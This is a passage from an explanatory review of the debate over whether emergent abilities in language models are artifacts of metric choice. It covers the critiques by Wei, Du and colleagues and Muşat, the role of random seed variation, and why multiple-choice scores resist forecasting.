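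This reassurance goes well beyond what the experiments show. Even if metrics caused every jump reported by 2023, future abilities might still appear suddenly for other reasons. Developers would also need to know which smooth metric to track for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

The preprint posted later that month was nearly as confident. In it, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", although they added that language models might still display such abilities. In the conference version, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The preprint also set their explanation against a theory by Caballero and colleagues, in which performance follows one power law up to a certain scale and then switches to another, but the conference version allows that both could be true, with some abilities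 appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. The vision experiments were the same in both versions, so they did not determine whether metric choice explains all emergent abilities or only some.

Later summaries vary in how much of this caution they keep. Berti and colleagues take the vision experiments to suggest that researchers can introduce emergent abilities artificially "in some cases". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, accepts that metrics explain some reported jumps and cites others that appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Slides for the ReFORM Reading Group, dated March 2026 and hosted by Stanford, give the paper's answer to whether emergence is real as "no". After the autoencoder experiment, the slides include the question "Should we care?" and a note that sudden transitions are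 common in mathematics. For example, a slight increase in the density of links in a large random network can take a large connected group of points from very unlikely to almost certain, without any choice of metric.

Some critics think the dispute over curves doesn't address what makes an ability emergent. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, counts an ability, such as recognizing cats, as emergent if it belongs to a network as a whole and no identifiable part accounts for it. By that standard, the digit classifiers may well have an emergent ability even though their accuracy rises smoothly. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but rescoring outputs can't test that claim because it doesn't show how a network produces them.

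### Jumps that continuous metrics don't remove

If metrics were wholly responsible for the jumps, every jump should disappear under a suitable continuous metric. Wei gives an apparent counterexample, the BIG-Bench task of transliterating text to and from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei also shows scores rising sharply at the same model size under several metrics that give partial credit.

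Partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve, however. BLEU, a translation metric used in BIG-Bench, compares runs of one to four words in the output with those in a reference text. If a model gets each word right with probability p, independently, it gets a run of n words right with probability p^n. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four results:

(p × p² × p³ × p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5

Raising p from 50% to 90% would then raise BLEU from 18% to 77% and exact match on five words from 3% to 59%. So BLEU is nonlinear in p, though less so than exact match, and Schaeffer and colleagues classify it as a sharp metric.

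The kink in the loss is harder to explain as a measurement artifact, because that explanation assumes that the loss is smooth. A model's average loss over all text can fall smoothly while its loss on one small task changes abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues could check that their image networks improved smoothly on the same task they rescored, but for a language model, researchers have to check each task separately. A kink could also be an accident of one training run, since researchers seldom train several models at each size.

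Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Exact match can't create this pattern from steady improvement, because p^L always rises when p rises. If an exact-match score fell, either the chance of getting a token right fell for a while, or errors on different tokens became less likely to coincide. This argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice scores, which also depend on the wrong options.

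The most thorough challenge comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, tested them about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and math word problems in both languages, scores for all three model sizes stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

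Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Both continuous metrics had a turning point near the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had also been improving before that point. This resembles the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions, by spreading its probability more evenly across the options. With four options and squared errors summed over all of them, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). Before the turning point, the models scored no better than 0.75.

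Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA chart. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance, although they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

This is good evidence that performance can start flat even under a different metric, but weaker evidence that it then jumps. Du and colleagues describe the improvement after the flat stretch as gradual. Very slow progress could also look flat, because the sampling error near chance is about 0.4 percentage points even with MMLU's 14,042 questions. They also plot performance against loss, mostly within training runs, rather than against model size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls as models grow, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, but the change may not look equally sharp when plotted against size.

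Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, tries to settle the matter with a proof. The task is to follow a chain of facts, as in "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", and give the answer directly. In each layer of a transformer, a position in the text can collect information from other positions. Muşat assumes that it can collect only from positions it already shares some information with. Under that assumption, the number of links a position has gathered can at most triple with each layer, so a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers. Five steps need three layers, and 14 steps need four. Muşat argues that a model with fewer layers than the minimum can't solve the task under any metric.

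The proof shows that an abrupt change with size is possible in principle, given its assumptions, but it is less clear whether it explains the reported jumps. A model with 24 layers meets the minimum for chains of over 100 billion steps, so the bound alone would rarely limit a large language model. Muşat expects the practical requirement to be higher, and small transformers trained on three-step chains used four attention heads where three would have been enough. Depth alone was also not enough when Muşat trained networks to give only the final item of a three-step chain, without the intermediate items as targets. None of them learned the task at any depth from one to eight layers. A model can also avoid the limit by writing out its intermediate steps and solving one link at a time. Where the formula applies, it gives the threshold in advance, so the resulting sharp jump would be predictable.

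*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* offers a third explanation, which is random variation between training runs. Across hundreds of random seeds on the same task, performance jumped suddenly with model size for some seeds and rose in a nearly straight line for others. At sizes near the jump, each network had either learned the skill or failed to, and the share that had learned it rose gradually with size. A jump on a chart with one network per size can therefore reflect a real difference between those networks, but the size at which it occurs depends partly on chance.

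Researchers found a similar split in a language model with about half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset part of the final layers at random, and trained the copies further on news text with 10% exam questions mixed in. Some copies then scored near 0% on MMLU because they didn't produce valid answers, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Much of this jump came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is less alarming than a sudden gain in language understanding would be.

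Chance also affects when a skill appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random initializations at each size. Abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention patterns a task required, and the timing varied between runs. These jumps happen during the training of a single model, but they are a plausible source of jumps between model sizes.

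Berti and colleagues review two further studies with conflicting results. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models abruptly began to memorize them above a certain size, even when memorization was measured by validation loss. Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Their result is weaker evidence about individual model families, because pooling models with different thresholds would smooth out the jumps.

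### Smooth curves can still be hard to forecast

A curve can be smooth in hindsight even if nobody could have forecast it, though Schaeffer and colleagues often pair "smooth" with "predictable". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," Li said. Wei thought a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the harsh score that matters, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Hu and colleagues' later forecasts from very low success rates partly answer this concern, at least for some tasks.

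In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), the original three researchers and a larger group studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced how a model's probabilities are turned into a score. The calculation starts with the probability of the correct option among everything the model could have written. It then counts only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The Brier score and accuracy both depend on these rescaled probabilities.

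For each question, they measured how closely each quantity followed training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probability to cover only the listed options, that share fell to 40%. It was about the same for the Brier score and lower for accuracy.

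The wrong options cause the trouble because improving models often give more probability to plausible wrong answers as well as to the right one.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 1% | 4% |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.5% | 8% |
| Loss on the correct option | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Correct option's share of the two | 67% | 33% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.44 |
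| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower loss but scores worse on every other metric, including the continuous Brier score. Shifts like this don't simply cancel out over many questions, because a change in a wrong option's probability affects accuracy only if that probability is close to the correct option's.

This finding qualifies the advice Schaeffer and colleagues gave in 2023, when they offered the Brier score as a remedy for apparent emergence. The Brier score can make a curve look smoother, but it doesn't restore the information needed to forecast the score. The digit experiment avoided this difficulty because its harsh score follows from the ordinary one. For a multiple-choice test, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct option,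 so it may be possible to fit trends to them. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the group left open whether such forecasts could be accurate.
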